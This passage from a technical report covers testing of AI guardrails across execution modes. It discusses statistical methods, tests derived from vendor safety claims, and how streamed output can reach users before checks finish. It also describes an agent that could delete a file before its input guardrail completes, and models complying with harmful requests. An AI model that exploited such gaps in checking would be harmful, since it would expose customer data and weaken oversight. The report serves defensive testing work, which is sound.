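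Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and found that nearly half of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark always got the same score. Removing those questions kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two later comparisons. The bank could choose its prompts this way, but the flip rate on the selected prompts would overstate the rate across the full set. It should also keep some stable prompts, because a missing output check can change the outcome of a request even when the model always gives the same answer.

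Faults in the wrapper usually take far fewer tests to find. If a fault lets through half of all canaries, five independent canaries have a 97% chance of exposing it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the bank repeats McNemar's test for 20 categories of request. If the modes are equally safe and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. At that threshold, the nine-to-one split would no longer count as significant.

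The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection against false positives as plain Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. For three tests with *p*-values of 0.004, 0.021 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two are significant. Plain Bonferroni compares all three with 0.017, so only the first is significant.

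The tester can also combine the categories. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways: pool all the flips, test the category with the strongest evidence of decline, or combine the *p*-values with Fisher's method. Pooling works best when a fault affects every category, and testing the worst category works best when it affects only one. If the tester uses all three and accepts an alarm from any of them, the false-alarm rate can at most triple.

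### Stopping early and the verdict "inconclusive"

Checking the *p*-value after every batch of prompts and stopping once it falls below 0.05 makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. A tester who wants to save money by stopping early can use a sequential test, which has a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, published in March, applies such a test to AI agents. It weighs two hypotheses, for example that a streaming mode handles at least 90% of test requests correctly, or that it handles at most 80%. After each trial, the tester adds a number to a running score:

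- for a correct outcome, ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12
- for an incorrect outcome, ln(0.2/0.1), or about +0.69

If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real decline, the mode passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89. Twenty correct outcomes in a row are enough to pass, and five incorrect ones are enough to fail.

*AgentAssay* also has a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose the required rate is 85% and the mode succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The 95% confidence interval, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval starts just above 85% and the mode passes. A sequential test that runs out of money before reaching either limit should also count as inconclusive, because otherwise a small test that finds nothing will look like evidence of safety.

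In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. It took exactly 22 every time because the agents passed every trial. The experiments therefore measured how many trials the test needs to confirm that nothing is wrong, and could not show whether it catches a decline. The test would also need more trials for a less reliable system. In the example above, a mode with a true success rate of 90% would need about 54 on average, according to the standard formula for this test.

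Bhardwaj reports a 100% saving when recorded runs replace new ones, but notes that testing a new version still requires new runs. Testing a new execution mode live also requires new runs.

### Turning documented claims into tests

Statistical tests can show that two modes differ, but deciding which one is wrong requires a specification. If the bank's policy is to mask every e-mail address, a mode that leaves one readable is at fault, even if most of the other modes do the same. If neither the policy nor the documentation covers the case, the product's owner has to decide what should happen.

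Moshood and colleagues' method, LEST, published in October 2026, derives tests from safety claims that developers have made themselves. The researchers used the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are documents that describe a model's expected behaviour and test results. They worked in five steps:

1. Software extracted 178 statements, and three researchers identified 56 of them as safety claims.
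2. The researchers judged that prompts could provide evidence for or against 29 of the claims.
3. They matched these claims with 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests. Only 17 claims had a suitable request.
4. They decided whether a change from refusal to compliance would contradict each claim. It would for 11 claims, of which 9 had a suitable request.
5. They generated 1,836 altered requests, sent them to both models and reviewed the apparent failures by hand.

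Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The confirmed failures came from only 11 of 167 pairings of a model with an original request, but they contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

Some of these contradictions depend on how one reads the claim. One claim was that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes abstains on questions in a bias benchmark, and that abstaining "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers counted a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample, though the claim can be read as applying only to the benchmark. They agreed only moderately with one another on which claims a refusal test could contradict.

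Six claims were untestable because they concerned a component, such as a guardrail, or a configuration in isolation. This is an obstacle for outsiders, but the bank can use replay to test its own guardrail alone.

Vendors also make claims about execution modes in their documentation. For example, TrueFoundry states that its input guardrails work the same way whether or not the answer is streamed, and always run before the request reaches the model. To test this, the bank could send a prompt containing a canary with and without streaming, and check that the guardrails block it both times and the model receives nothing.

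LEST reports a claim as "no counterexample observed" if it passes the tests, and "not covered" if no request tested it. The bank could use the same labels for its own policy rules.

### When the vendor documents the difference

The most disputed case is a stream that delivers text before the output check finishes. Vendors present it as a trade-off, and OpenAI labels the streaming option in its guardrail library "Fast but Less Safe". In its favour, developers who need full checking can choose the slower option, and even a late check can stop the rest of the answer and leave a record.

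OpenAI took a similar position on input checks in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In GitHub's *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (2025), a developer pointed out that the guardrail ran at the same time as the agent's first step, so an agent with access to files might delete one before a guardrail against deletion had finished. A maintainer replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run the check first in their own code. OpenAI's current documentation describes an option for developers who "prefer safety and cost over latency".

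Critics reply that a guardrail is meant to keep certain text from the user, and nobody can take back text the user has read. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) calls output guardrails on streams "quietly broken", though it attributes this to the conflict between speed and checking rather than to a bug in any particular guardrail. Yu and colleagues also list text already sent as a risk, and acknowledge that holding back each sentence, as SentGuard does, reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

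Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) calls the toolkit's guardrails "decorative" when streaming is on. It argues that, for companies with compliance duties, this is worse than having no guardrails because it gives the appearance of filtering. Theory Delta based these claims on the source code and did not run the software.

A check that stops an answer after part of it has been shown can fairly be called "decorative" if the harm comes from a single detail, such as an e-mail address, which a customer can read in a second. The word is too strong if the harm builds up over a long answer and the check stops it near the beginning.

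Documentation alone can't settle whether a difference is a fault or permitted, because developers describe the same behaviour differently. TrueFoundry tells customers that output guardrails do not run on streamed answers and that they should turn streaming off if they need those checks. Netresearch's extension had the same gap, but Netresearch called the unchecked streams an "unscreened, unaudited blind spot" in its design record, which TYPO3 hosts.

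A tester can avoid much of the argument over what counts as a fault by asking separately whether the software does what its vendor promises and whether the product does what its owner requires. If the bank streams unchecked text in a documented mode, the vendor has no bug to fix. But the bank's policy forbids showing one customer's e-mail address to another, so its product has a fault, and changing a setting may fix it. A company whose assistant suggests recipes might accept the same difference. In either case, the test report should keep the difference and record who accepted it and why.

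### Looking for faults that every mode shares

In the bank's test, both modes complied with 90 of the harmful requests, nine times the number that flipped between modes. Comparing the modes would not have flagged these 90, because their results matched. The bank knows about them only because it had labelled every request in the set as harmful beforehand.

Ordinary traffic has no such labels, so the tester should have people read a random sample of the cases where the modes agree. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no violations, the rate among all such answers is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the cases their automatic judges flagged, and acknowledge that they may have missed real failures as a result.

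A reference checker can cover far more answers if the rule is exact, such as one about card numbers. Bhardwaj likewise recommends fixed rules over judging models where possible. If the policy needs a judging model, it should be a different model from the guardrail's, because the same model would probably repeat the guardrail's mistakes. A different model may still share some of them, so people should also check a sample of its verdicts.

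The bank can also verify its tests by switching off a check in every mode of a private copy of the assistant. Comparing the modes should then show no differences, but the canaries should fail in every mode. If the canaries still pass, they are not testing that check.
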